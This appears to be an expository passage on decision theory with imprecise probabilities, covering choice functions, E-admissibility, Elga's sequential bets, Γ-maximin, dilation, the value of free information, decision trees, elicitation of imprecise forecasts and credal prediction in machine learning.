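In practice, nobody can observe an agent's choices from every possible menu, but a few past choices can be enough to settle a new one. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) gives the example of a farming company that does not know whether regulations will let it deliver a large order. We can write each option as its utility if the company can deliver, followed by its utility if it cannot. The company's adviser once chose (−4, 8) over (3, 1). The adviser is now ill, and the company must choose from (−3, 4), (0, 1) and (4, −3).

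Choosing (−4, 8) over (3, 1) meant giving up 7 if delivery was possible in exchange for gaining 7 if it was not. Choosing (−3, 4) over (4, −3) is the same trade, and choosing it over (0, 1) is the same trade scaled down from 7 to 3. The company should therefore choose (−3, 4) if it wants to be consistent with the adviser's earlier choice.

Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, give a general method for agents that follow E-admissibility. The method finds the largest set of measures compatible with the known rejections. A larger set never leads to more rejections, so the largest set adds as few new rejections as possible.

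Their example has three states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. From one menu of four acts, the agent rejects all but (−1, 2, −2). From another menu, it rejects (−1, 2, −2) itself and may keep either of the other two acts. Under any compatible measure, each rejected act must be worse than some act that the agent did not reject:

| Rejected act | Acts that could be better | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
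| (−2, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, −2) | p₁ > p₃ |
| (0, 3, −11) | (−1, 2, −2) | p₃ > 0.1 |
| (0, −7, −1) | (−1, 2, −2) | p₂ > 0.1 |
| (−1, 2, −2) | (2, 5, −9) or (0, −2, −1) | p₃ < 0.3 or p₂ < 0.2 |

The "or" in the last row means that the set is a union of two convex pieces, one with p₃ < 0.3 and the other with p₂ < 0.2, and this union is not convex.

Now the agent faces a new menu:

| Act | Expected utility |
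|---|---|
| X = (1, −3, 1) | 1 − 4p₂ |
| Y = (1, 1, −2) | 1 − 3p₃ |
| Z = (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

X is best at (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) and Y is best at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both measures satisfy all the constraints, so the agent keeps X and Y. Z is best only if p₂ is at least 0.25 and p₃ is at least 1/3, which the last constraint rules out, so the agent rejects Z. (The paper's final line lists X and Z as the survivors, but its own argument shows that they are X and Y.)

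Taking the convex hull would undo this rejection. The set contains the measures (0.44, 0.15, 0.41) and (0.32, 0.39, 0.29), so its convex hull contains their midpoint, (0.38, 0.27, 0.35). At that midpoint, X is worth −0.08, Y is worth −0.05 and Z is best.

For larger problems, the algorithm goes through the pieces one by one. For each piece, it picks one possible better act for each rejected act, which gives a list of linear constraints. It then solves a linear feasibility problem to check whether any measure satisfies these constraints and makes the new act best. The agent keeps the act as soon as one check succeeds and rejects it if all fail. If we start with the piece where p₃ < 0.3, X and Y take one check each and Z takes two.

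The constraints are strict inequalities, which linear programs cannot handle directly. Decadt and colleagues therefore let the weights on the states sum to any positive number and require each difference to be at least 1 instead of greater than 0. Any measure that satisfies the strict inequalities also satisfies the new constraints after we multiply it by a large enough number.

The number of pieces can grow quickly. Ten rejected acts with three possible better acts each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. If each rejected act has only one possible better act, there is a single piece, a polyhedral credal set without some of its boundary.

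The method also detects contradictions, because no measure satisfies the constraints if the rejections are inconsistent. Inconsistencies can arise when someone records every choice as a rejection of the alternatives. A person who cannot compare two acts may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the record would then imply that each is better than the other. Developers of AI systems that learn from human preferences usually make people choose between two answers, with no way to report that they cannot compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who face such forced choices will appear irrational to the system, and argue that AI assistants must therefore allow for incomplete preferences.

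## What goes wrong when choices come in sequence?

The axioms for choice functions compare an agent's choices from different menus, but they treat each choice as the only one the agent will make. An agent that faces several choices in a row can choose permissibly every time and still end up worse off in every state than if it had followed another plan. A second problem is that an agent with a credal set may prefer not to receive new information.

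### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a pair of bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities. Suppose both bets are on the same toss of the coin whose probability p of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −2.5 | 8 |
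| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −3 | 7.5 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone offers the agent bet A, then bet B as soon as it has answered. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about the coin in between, and cares only about its total payoff.

An agent with a single prior never refuses both bets, because it accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. With the credal set, each bet's expected utility is positive under some priors and negative under others. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the agent to refuse A and then B, although accepting both would have made it 5 better off for certain.

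Levi accepted this consequence in a similar case, on the grounds that an agent has no obligation to use the same probability distribution for both choices. Elga finds it absurd, but admits to having no argument beyond asking readers to imagine an agent that refuses both bets. Elga then considers four ways to rule this out while keeping the credal set:

- *Use the midpoint.* At p = 0.49 the agent accepts both bets. But it must then value a ticket that pays 100 on heads at exactly 49, and evidence too thin to fix a probability should not fix a price.
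- *Narrow the credal set.* An agent that refuses A discards every measure with p below 0.6, and so accepts B. But its own choice tells it nothing about the coin, just as putting on a raincoat is not evidence of rain.
- *Make a plan.* An agent that refuses A forms a plan to accept B and sticks to it.
- *Judge the sequence.* Each refusal is permissible, but the two together are not.

Elga argues against the last two by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. She has just refused A and must decide about B. If nobody had offered her A, accepting or refusing B would have the same consequences for her, and she would have the same beliefs about the coin. So if she may refuse B in one situation, she may refuse it in the other.

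Elga concludes that there is no acceptable rule for acting on a credal set. This conclusion requires each agent to have precise probabilities, but it does not require agents with the same evidence to have the same probabilities.

### Looking ahead

Γ-maximin seems to do badly here, because each bet on its own has a negative lower expectation. But an agent that considers both choices together can work backwards from the second:

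- If it has accepted A, accepting B gives it a sure 5, while refusing B leaves it with A alone, whose lower expectation is −2.5. It will accept B.
- If it has refused A, accepting B has a lower expectation of −3, while refusing B gives 0. It will refuse B.

The first choice is therefore between a sure 5 and a sure 0, so the agent accepts both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defend Γ-maximin against Elga's argument in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes it. The comparison with Sally is no problem either, because this agent refuses B whenever it does not hold A, whether or not it was offered A.

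According to Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, this reasoning requires the agent to know its own credal set, remember its first choice, and be certain both that it will choose rationally the second time and that its beliefs about the coin will not change. Chandler proves that, under these conditions, an agent that uses Γ-maximin always accepts at least one bet, while interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility still permit an agent to refuse both.

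Chandler does not settle whether Γ-maximax also passes the test, but it does. After refusing A, the agent can refuse B only if the upper probability of heads is at most 0.4. In that case, bet A alone is worth at least 5 under every measure, while refusing both bets yields nothing, so the agent would have accepted A.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with imprecise credences cannot predict their own choices in this way. Someone with no clear opinion about whether it will rain on a distant New Year's Day might pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does, but could easily have refused with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani takes this instability to be a mark of imprecise credence, so a reply that assumes stable choices misdescribes the people it is meant to defend.

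The objection is strong if Γ-maximin is supposed to describe people who decide on a whim. It is much weaker against an agent that writes down its constraints and computes every choice from them, because such an agent can predict its later choices by running the same computation in advance. But an agent that follows maximality or E-admissibility cannot predict whether it will accept B, even if it knows its credal set perfectly, because the rule does not determine that choice.

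### Sticking to a plan

An agent that follows maximality or E-admissibility can avoid refusing both bets by choosing a complete plan at the start. Its four options are to take A alone, B alone, both bets or neither. Taking both bets is better than taking neither under every measure, so the two rules reject "neither" and keep the other three plans.

Elga objects that Sally has no reason to follow her plan once she has refused A. But she has no reason to break it either, because her rule permits her to accept or refuse B. She needs some way to choose, and her plan can provide one without requiring an act that her rule forbids. Elga would say that breaking the plan is still not irrational, which seems right if the second choice is considered alone. However, an agent that habitually follows its plans never forgoes the sure 5, while an agent without this habit sometimes does. Defenders of *resolute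 choice*, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, argue for sticking to plans on similar grounds.

Other replies build the link between choices into the decision rule. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, describes three of them:

- Sarah Moss proposes that the agent "identifies with" one measure in its credal set and maximises expected utility under it. The agent can switch to another measure, but rarely does, so it will normally use the same one for both bets.
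- Rohan Sud's rule forbids a choice now if it belongs to a sequence that no measure supports and another choice does not. Refusing A could lead to refusing both bets, so the agent must accept A.
- On Susanna Rinard's theory, it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse A, and indeterminate whether it may refuse B. But refusing both is wrong under every measure, so it is determinately impermissible.

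In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) treats imprecise credence as a form of vagueness, as Rinard does, and argues that this makes it possible to evade Elga's argument.

Bradley tests the three rules on Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls. The agent first bets on red or on black. The first ball is then returned to the urn, and the agent bets on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow" for a second draw. Most people choose red and then "black or yellow". As before, no single measure supports a strict preference for both choices, so the pair counts as a mistake under all three rules. If the probability of black is exactly 1/3, both choices are ties, but then a tiny bonus for betting on black would change the first choice, and people who dislike unknown probabilities would not switch so easily.

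This result is awkward for the three rules, because Ellsberg's urn is one of the usual reasons for adopting credal sets. Bradley adds that Γ-maximin requires the common pattern, which is true if the agent evaluates each bet separately. But a Γ-maximin agent avoids Elga's trap only by adding up its payoffs, and doing so here changes the result. If b is the probability of black, betting on black and then on "red or yellow" wins b + (1 − b) = 1 on average, whatever b is. The common pattern also wins 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 on average. An agent that counts its total winnings is therefore indifferent between the two plans, so Γ-maximin permits the common pattern but does not require it.

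### Updating a credal set

So far, the agent has learned nothing between its choices. When it does observe something, the standard method is to update every member of the credal set by Bayes' rule. If the agent observes an event E, each measure π that gives E a positive probability becomes the measure with

π(H | E) = π(H and E) / π(E) for every event H.

With a polyhedral set, the agent needs to update only the vertices, provided each of them gives E a positive probability. If π is a weighted average of vertices v₁, …, v_T with weights w₁, …, w_T, then the updated π is a weighted average of the updated vertices, with weights wᵢvᵢ(E)/π(E). The new set is therefore also polyhedral. For example, suppose the agent learns that the tossed soup can did not land on its side. The vertex (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) now gives heads a probability of 0.50/0.65, or 0.77, and (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) gives it 0.15/0.65,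 or 0.23. The other four vertices give values in between, so the probability of heads ranges from 0.23 to 0.77.

An agent with a wide credal set can learn slowly. Suppose the agent does not know a coin's bias, and each measure in its set corresponds to having already seen ten tosses, with between one and nine heads. After three heads in four real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 4/14 to 12/14. An agent with a single uniform prior over the bias gives heads a probability of 2/3.

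In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) simulate agents that play 1,000 games of five coin tosses. In each game, the agents watch four tosses and can then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, at randomly generated odds. Agents with the evenly spread prior do well, while those with wide credal sets learn more slowly and make worse bets. The researchers know of no decision rule that avoids this problem. Updating with Dempster–Shafer theory instead gives bounds that are at least as tight, but it does not remove the disadvantage. The comparison concerns short-run performance, since in many problems both kinds of agent eventually make the same decisions. Because it measures payoffs, it does not show that the evenly spread prior better described what the agent knew at the start.

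### When news widens the interval

Updating can also make an agent's probabilities less precise. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin F and, independently, the coin with unknown bias. The agent sees neither result, but learns whether the two coins match. Before the news, F has a probability of 0.5 of having landed heads. Under every measure in the credal set, the probability that the coins match is

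0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

If they match, the probability that F landed heads becomes 0.5p/0.5 = p. If they differ, it becomes 1 − p.

| News | Probability of this news | Probability that F landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| the coins match | 0.5 | between 0.28 and 0.70 |
| the coins differ | 0.5 | between 0.30 and 0.72 |

This is called *dilation*, which means that the interval for an event widens whichever way the observation turns out. It seems strange that an agent can know it will become less certain about F without knowing what it will observe. This happens because, once the agent learns that the coins match, F landed heads exactly when the other coin did, so a question about a fair coin has become a question about a coin of unknown bias.

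Some philosophers consider dilation a reason to reject the standard update. Bradley and Steele (2016) disagree in *Can free evidence be bad?* and look for a solution in the decision rule instead.

### Paying to avoid free information

For an agent with a single prior, free information can never reduce expected utility before the agent receives it. Good proved this in 1967. Let X be the act that is best without the news. The expected utility of X is its average over the possible items of news. After each item, the agent can still choose X, and may find something better. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), from a summer school on imprecise probability, puts the proof in one line, which in our notation is

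max over Y of E(Y) = E(X) = E(E(X | news)) ≤ E(max over Y of E(Y | news)).

Bradley and Steele use two urns, one full of black marbles and one full of white, to show how information can make a bet more valuable. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from, and the bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without further information, the bet has an expected value of 1. An agent that first learns which urn was chosen will bet only if it is the black one, so its expected value before learning is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

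The theorem fails for Γ-maximin. Suppose the agent can pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if F landed heads, and can first learn for free whether the coins match.

- Without the news, the ticket is worth 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the agent buys it.
- If the coins match, the ticket's lower expectation is 0.28 − 0.45 = −0.17, so the agent refuses it.
- If they differ, its lower expectation is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the agent again refuses it.

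An agent that looks ahead knows it will refuse the ticket whatever the news is, so hearing the news leads to a payoff of 0. It will therefore pay up to 0.05 to avoid hearing it.

This is puzzling because Good's theorem applies to every measure in the credal set. Under p = 0.28, an agent should buy only if the coins differ, and the news raises its expected gain from 0.05 to 0.135. Under p = 0.70, it should buy only if they match, and the gain rises to 0.125. At p = 0.5, the news makes no difference. So listening does not lower the expected gain under any measure in the set.

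Bradley and Steele resolve the puzzle by thinking of the credal set as a committee. Each member would welcome the news if that member alone controlled the later choice. But the whole committee makes that choice, and under Γ-maximin the most pessimistic member always prevents the committee from buying. A member who knows this will agree to avoid the news.

Maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to buy or refuse the ticket whichever news it hears. The agent therefore cannot predict what it will do, and the expected utility of listening is a range even under a single measure. Bradley and Steele extend maximality to this case. Their rule rejects an option only if, under every measure, the highest expected utility it could lead to is lower than the lowest that some rival could lead to. They prove that an agent following this rule may pay to avoid free information but never has to. It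 never has to because, by Good's theorem, listening and then making the best later choices is at least as good under each measure as not listening.

The extended rule permits a surprisingly large fee for avoiding the news. If p = 0.28, an agent that listens might buy the ticket when the coins match and refuse it when they differ, for an expected loss of 0.085. Paying 0.135 to avoid the news and then buying the ticket gives the same expected loss, so the rule permits any fee up to 0.135, although the ticket is worth only 0.05. The agent would lose nothing if it never bought the ticket, but it cannot count on refusing if it cannot predict or commit to its later choices. Bradley and Steele accept a rule that only permits paying to avoid the news, and consider it better than one that requires paying. Because the permitted fee is so large, their agent would probably also benefit from making a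 plan.

### Seidenfeld's comparison of two rules

Seidenfeld used a similar problem in 2004 to argue for E-admissibility over Γ-maximin. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give an adapted version. An event E has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and someone tosses a fair coin independently of it. The agent has three main options:

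1. Pay 0.40 for a sure 0.40, for a net payoff of 0.
2. Pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E occurs, or if it lands tails and E does not occur. The chance of winning is 0.5 under every measure, so the net value is 0.10.
3. Pay 0.35 to see the coin first, and then choose between a sure 0.40, a bet of 1 on E and a bet of 1 against E.

(A fourth option is the reverse of the ticket, which is also worth 0.10.)

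Under the third option, the agent could reproduce the ticket at a lower price by betting on E after heads and against E after tails, for a net value of 0.15. But once it has seen the coin, the lower expectation of each bet is 0.25, so under Γ-maximin it takes the sure 0.40. Because it foresees this choice, it values the third option at 0.05 and chooses the ticket, paying 0.05 more to avoid seeing the coin.

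Under E-admissibility, the agent never takes the sure 0.40 after seeing the coin, because the better of the two bets is worth at least 0.5 under every measure. Kikuti and colleagues find that the agent chooses the third option in every E-admissible plan.

This advantage depends on the agent following one of those plans. Bradley and Steele point out that some of Seidenfeld's remarks treat each measure as if it determined the later choices. Suppose the probability of E is 0.25 and the agent, deciding afresh, bets on E whichever way the coin lands. The third option then has an expected value of 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10, which is worse than the ticket. Under E-admissibility, an agent that cannot commit to a plan may therefore still have some reason to buy the ticket, while under Γ-maximin it must buy the ticket or its reverse.

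### Whole plans and backward induction

A *resolute* agent compares complete plans at the start and follows the one it chooses. A *consequentialist* agent, also called "sophisticated", decides again at each point, considers only what can still happen, and treats its own later choices as facts to predict. Bradley and Steele compare the consequentialist agent to Odysseus, who would most like to remain untied, hear the sirens and stay on board. He predicts that he would jump into the sea if he were untied, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

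*Backward induction* starts at the last choices, discards the continuations that the decision rule rejects there, and works back to the first choice using those that remain. With a single prior that gives every event positive probability, it finds the same plans as comparing all plans at the start. With a credal set, whether the two methods agree depends on the decision rule.

Under maximality and E-admissibility, an agent using backward induction can safely discard any continuation that its rule rejects. For maximality, suppose a plan includes a continuation that is worse than another under every updated measure. Swapping in the better continuation improves the whole plan under every original measure, so the first plan was not maximal. For E-admissibility, if a measure makes a whole plan best, the updated measure also makes each of the plan's continuations best.

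The agent must still compare the combinations that remain. With Elga's bets, it can't rule out any option at the second choice. It can rule out refusing both bets only by comparing all four complete plans at the first choice. Even after finding the right plans, it can still end up with neither bet if it refuses A and then evaluates B without taking that refusal into account.

Under Γ-maximin, backward induction can discard the best plan. Before the agent hears whether the coins match, the plan to buy the ticket on F regardless of the news has an expected utility of 0.05 under every measure. Every other plan has a lower expectation of at most 0, so a resolute agent listens and buys. Backward induction eliminates this plan because the agent would refuse the ticket after either item of news. It also eliminates the best plan under Γ-maximax, which is to buy only if the coins differ, with an upper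 expectation of 0.135, because Γ-maximax recommends buying after either item of news.

Interval dominance can keep a plan at the start even though it would reject one of the plan's choices later. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent chooses between a sure 2 and a sure 1, or receives act 1 from the first coin example, whose expected utility lies between 1.12 and 2.80. If the choice arises, interval dominance rejects the sure 1. But the plan with the sure 2 has an expected utility between 1.56 and 2.40, and the plan with the sure 1 has one between 1.06 and 1.90. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance keeps both plans if the agent compares them at the start. Backward induction gives the more sensible answer, because the plan with the sure 1 has an expected utility 0.5 lower under every measure.

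One way to reconcile Γ-maximin with backward induction is to require the credal set to be *rectangular*, which means that it contains every measure formed by combining any of its probabilities for the news with any of its updated measures after each item of news. The worst cases after different items can then all belong to one measure. In the example of the two coins, the worst case is p = 0.28 if they match and p = 0.70 if they differ. A rectangular set would have to include a measure that combines the two, under which F lands heads with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.29. The agent would then refuse the ticket even without the news and have no reason to avoid listening, but it would no longer believe that F is fair.

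*Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2018) gives a reason for a restriction of this kind. Economists usually assume that the agent uses the same decision tree as they do, and Hill argues that this implies that the agent's initial beliefs have a particular form. An agent whose beliefs lack that form does not think it is facing the economist's tree, so its apparent refusal of free information may need another interpretation. This argument helps when the economist has guessed the tree, but not when the agent has drawn it. Alternatively, the agent can keep the original set and take account of what it could have gained if the news had been different, as in the infra-Bayesian update.

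### Computing plans in a decision tree

A *decision tree* has a branch for every choice the agent can make and every way an uncertain event can turn out. Each path through the tree ends in a utility. The probability of reaching the end of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and these products make the calculations harder.

Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, use a version of Seidenfeld's problem in which the coin's probability of heads, q, lies between 0.4 and 0.5. If p is the probability of E, the ticket wins with probability

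qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

This expression is linear in p when q is fixed, but here both are unknown, so finding its smallest value requires a *multilinear* program. The solver replaces each product with a new variable, which gives a linear program whose solution bounds the true answer. It then splits the ranges of the variables and repeats until each new variable is close enough to the product it replaces.

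The 2010 paper shows how to avoid this if the constraints are *separately specified*, so that the limits on the probability at one point in the tree do not depend on the probabilities elsewhere. Instead of p, the program uses x, the probability that the coin lands heads and E occurs. The condition that E has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 after heads becomes

0.25q ≤ x ≤ 0.75q,

which is linear in x and q. The same substitution works after tails, and an ordinary linear program can then find the lower or upper expectation of a plan.

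But the program no longer requires E to have the same probability after heads as after tails. Adding that requirement would bring back the products. Without it, the credal set is larger, so the agent can reject fewer options. When Kikuti and colleagues let the probability of E vary separately on each path of Seidenfeld's problem, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility rejected only the sure payment at the start. When the probability was the same on every path, all three rules also rejected the ticket.

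Another example in the 2005 paper may show the same effect. An oil prospector can drill for $70,000, and can first pay $10,000 for soundings that give some indication of how much oil there is. Γ-maximin recommends taking the soundings and drilling unless they show no structure in the rock. Kikuti and colleagues report that three plans are E-admissible: this one, drilling without soundings, and paying for the soundings but drilling whatever they show. The last plan always leaves the prospector $10,000 worse off than drilling without soundings. It can be best only if the calculation lets the probability of oil depend on whether the prospector takes soundings, so an agent that knows taking soundings can't affect whether there is oil should discard the plan.

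The 2010 algorithm works backwards through the tree with any of the usual rules. At each decision, it lists every action with every combination of the plans kept at later decisions. If an action can lead to three later decisions with two kept plans each, there are eight combinations. The algorithm then applies the chosen rule to the list as if the items were acts in a single choice. With Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax or the Hurwicz rule, it keeps one plan at each decision. With interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility, it may keep several, so the lists at earlier decisions can become long.

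Kikuti and colleagues tested how large a tree they could handle by computing the lower expectation of a single plan in trees with random utilities and probability bounds. In their symmetric trees, every path passes through the same N events in the same order, so the linear program has 2ᴺ variables. On a computer with two dual-core processors, the linear program ran quickly for up to ten events, or 1,024 variables. The multilinear program took minutes with five events and often failed to converge.

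Trees in which every branch leads to a different event are much harder to solve. With five levels, such a tree has 31 events, and its linear program has 2³¹ variables (more than two billion). Kikuti and colleagues suggest *column generation*, which works with a small part of the program at a time and solves an auxiliary problem to choose which variable to add next. Researchers in probabilistic logic have used it on problems with hundreds of variables.

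If the constraints are separately specified, an agent that uses Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, the Hurwicz rule or interval dominance can avoid building such a large program. Once it has settled a later decision, it can replace that part of the tree with the lower and upper expectations of each surviving plan. Maximality and E-admissibility do not allow this shortcut, because the agent cannot tell from two plans' intervals whether one plan is better than the other under every measure.

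## Where do the constraints come from, and how far can they be trusted?

So far, we have taken the constraints on the credal set as given. They can come from the prices at which an agent would bet, from judgements about probabilities, from experts or from data. If they are wrong, the agent may reject an act that it should have kept.

### Turning judgements into inequalities

Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry, with probabilities r, s and d. An agent's judgements translate as follows:

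| Judgement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The agent would pay up to 0.30 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains | r ≥ 0.30 |
| The agent would sell that ticket for 0.60 | r ≤ 0.60 |
| Dry weather has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 ≤ d ≤ 0.5 |
| Rain is at least twice as likely as snow | r − 2s ≥ 0 |
| If it is not dry, the probability of rain is at most 0.8 | 0.8s − 0.2r ≥ 0 |

The last constraint is a rearrangement of r ≤ 0.8(r + s). Together, the constraints put the probability of snow between 0.10 and about 0.27, although the agent never stated a range for snow. They also raise the lower bound on rain from 0.30 to 1/3.

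An agent that pays 0.30 for the ticket accepts that r is at least 0.30, but if it refuses to pay 0.31, it may have no view about whether r is higher. It may also name cautious prices because it suspects that the seller has seen a better forecast, which would make it look more uncertain about the weather than it is.

With several experts, the result depends on how far the agent trusts them. Suppose one expert puts the coin's probability of heads, p, between 0.28 and 0.55, and another puts it between 0.45 and 0.70. An agent that trusts both can impose all four bounds, which leaves 0.45 to 0.55. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility then each leave only Act 3. An agent that is sure only that at least one expert is right must allow everything from 0.28 to 0.70, as in the original problem.

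### Paying for an honest interval

If a forecaster supplies the constraints, the agent may want to reward honest reports. A *scoring rule* can do this for a single probability. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability q of rain receives 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p.

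*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* proves that no such rule works for sets of probabilities. The rule would have to make an honest report do at least as well as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's set, and better under at least one. Any rule that meets even the first of these conditions gives the same reward for every report.

Suppose one forecaster is sure that the probability of rain is 0.7, and another can say only that it is between 0 and 1. The first must expect at least as much payment from reporting 0.7 as from reporting "0 to 1". The second must expect at least as much from "0 to 1" as from 0.7 under every probability, including 0.7. The two reports therefore have the same expected payment when the probability is 0.7. The same argument applies to every other probability, so a forecaster can always report "0 to 1" without lowering their expected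 payment.

One proposed solution is to involve the decision maker who will use the forecast. The decision maker announces how it will weight the probabilities in the reported set, acts on the result, and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the utility. Honest reporting is then never worse for the forecaster than lying, but it may be no better. If the decision maker gives equal weight to both ends of an interval, a forecaster who believes the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 can report exactly 0.7 and receive the same payment.

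To prevent this, the decision maker draws the weights at random after receiving the report, and tells the forecaster only the distribution they come from. Suppose every division of the weight between the two ends is equally likely, and the decision maker's utility is the score above, with the weighted probability as q. A forecaster who believes "0.6 to 0.8" but reports 0.7 then loses 0.0033 on average, before accounting for the forecaster's share. Honesty is therefore strictly better, but the incentive is weak.

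The scheme also works only if the decision is sensitive to the forecast. With the coin's six acts, reports of "0.45 to 0.60" and "0.50 to 0.55" both lead to act 3 whatever the weights, so the forecaster is paid the same for either. The proof assumes that forecasters evaluate their own prospects with the decision maker's weights. It does not cover a forecaster who cares only about the worst case.

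### Building a set from data

Machine-learning systems often build credal sets from an *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same task. Each model gives a probability for every class, for example each possible diagnosis. The system can take the convex hull of these predictions, or record the lowest and highest probability for each class and allow every distribution whose probabilities lie within these bounds. The second set, called a *box*, always contains the convex hull.

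An ensemble's models may agree simply because they were trained in similar ways. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the set by how well a model fits the data. A model's *likelihood* is the probability it gives to the observed data. The method keeps every model whose likelihood is at least α times that of the best model, where α is between 0 and 1.

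For example, suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The best-fitting value of p is 0.6, and the relative likelihood of any other value is

(p/0.6)⁶ × ((1 − p)/0.4)⁴.

At α = 0.9, the credal set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67, which would exclude the true value, 0.5, if the coin were fair. At α = 0.8, it runs from 0.49 to 0.70. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, the set at α = 0.8 narrows to between 0.57 and 0.63.

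Neural networks have too many possible settings to check them all, so Löhr and colleagues train several networks and stop each at a different relative likelihood between α and 1. They start the networks with strong biases towards different classes so that the predictions begin far apart. To test whether the resulting credal sets contained the true distribution, they used data that many people had labelled and treated the spread of labels as the truth. Lowering α made the sets contain the true distribution more often, but also made them wider.

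Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, compute the intervals from one trained model, without training more. They raise or lower the model's score for a class until its likelihood on the training data falls to α times the original value. The two limits give the interval for that class. The method needs little enough compute to use on large models, but it considers only one kind of change to the model, so the intervals may be narrower than those from all models that fit well enough.

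### When the box and the hull disagree

The choice between the box and the convex hull can change which acts are ruled out. In a simulated triage task from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a patient is healthy, has flu or has sepsis, and the agent tries to minimize loss. Suppose one model gives these conditions probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and another gives (0.70, 0.05, 0.25).

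| Action | Cost if healthy | If flu | If sepsis | Expected cost, model 1 | Model 2 | At (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 4 | 20 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 6.00 |
| Treat for flu | 6 | 1 | 14 | 6.10 | 7.75 | 6.75 |
| Intensive care | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.60 | 6.30 | 5.50 |

Sending the patient home has the lowest expected loss under both models, and therefore throughout their convex hull. With the hull, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all reject the other two actions. But the box also contains (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), which combines the first model's probability of health with the second's probability of sepsis. Intensive care has the lowest expected loss at that point, so with the box all three rules also keep intensive care.

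Löhr and colleagues use boxes to simplify some calculations, but acknowledge that the boxes are larger than necessary. The larger set is less likely to make an agent wrongly reject an action, but even a box may be too small if the ensemble omits some plausible models.

Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, call a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution, and consider it unrealistic to assume validity in practice. They want to give the user a short list of labels that includes the right one with, say, 90% probability. If the set is valid and the system may include labels at random, a linear program with one constraint per vertex finds the shortest list on average. Without assuming validity, they adjust the required probability using test cases with a known true distribution. This can compensate for a poor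 credal set, but such test cases are rare.

### Fitting a set to each case

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, published in October 2026, builds a separate credal set for each new case. A trained network represents each case as a list of numbers, and the method finds the 200 training cases whose lists are most similar to the new case's. Each of these counts towards its own class with a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its similarity. The method then applies the relative-likelihood test to the weighted counts and turns the result into a box.

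If the weighted counts for two classes are 6 and 4, the calculation is the same as for six heads in ten tosses. At α = 0.8, the first class then has a probability between 0.49 and 0.70. If the new case is unusual and the counts are only 0.6 and 0.4, the best estimate is still 0.6, but the range widens to 0.28 to 0.87.

The decision rule is Γ-maximin applied to large losses. The aim is to reduce the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 10%. For a threshold v, the agent chooses the action a that minimises

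the largest value, over π in the credal set, of E_π(max(loss of a − v, 0)).

The agent chooses v using data it has set aside. For a fixed v, the expression inside the expectation is a new loss for each state, so the expectation is still linear in the probabilities.

In the example above, suppose v = 4. Over the box, the expected excess cost is at most 4.0 for sending the patient home, 3.9 for treating flu and 2.8 for intensive care. The rule therefore chooses intensive care, although sending the patient home has the lowest expected cost under both models.

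The researchers tested the sets and the decision rule on several tasks:

- **Unfamiliar images.** They compared their sets with those from six other credal methods. When they blurred or otherwise corrupted images of blood cells, their sets widened much more as accuracy fell. Their method was also the best at detecting images from outside the training data. In one comparison it scored 0.931, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the best alternative scored 0.918.
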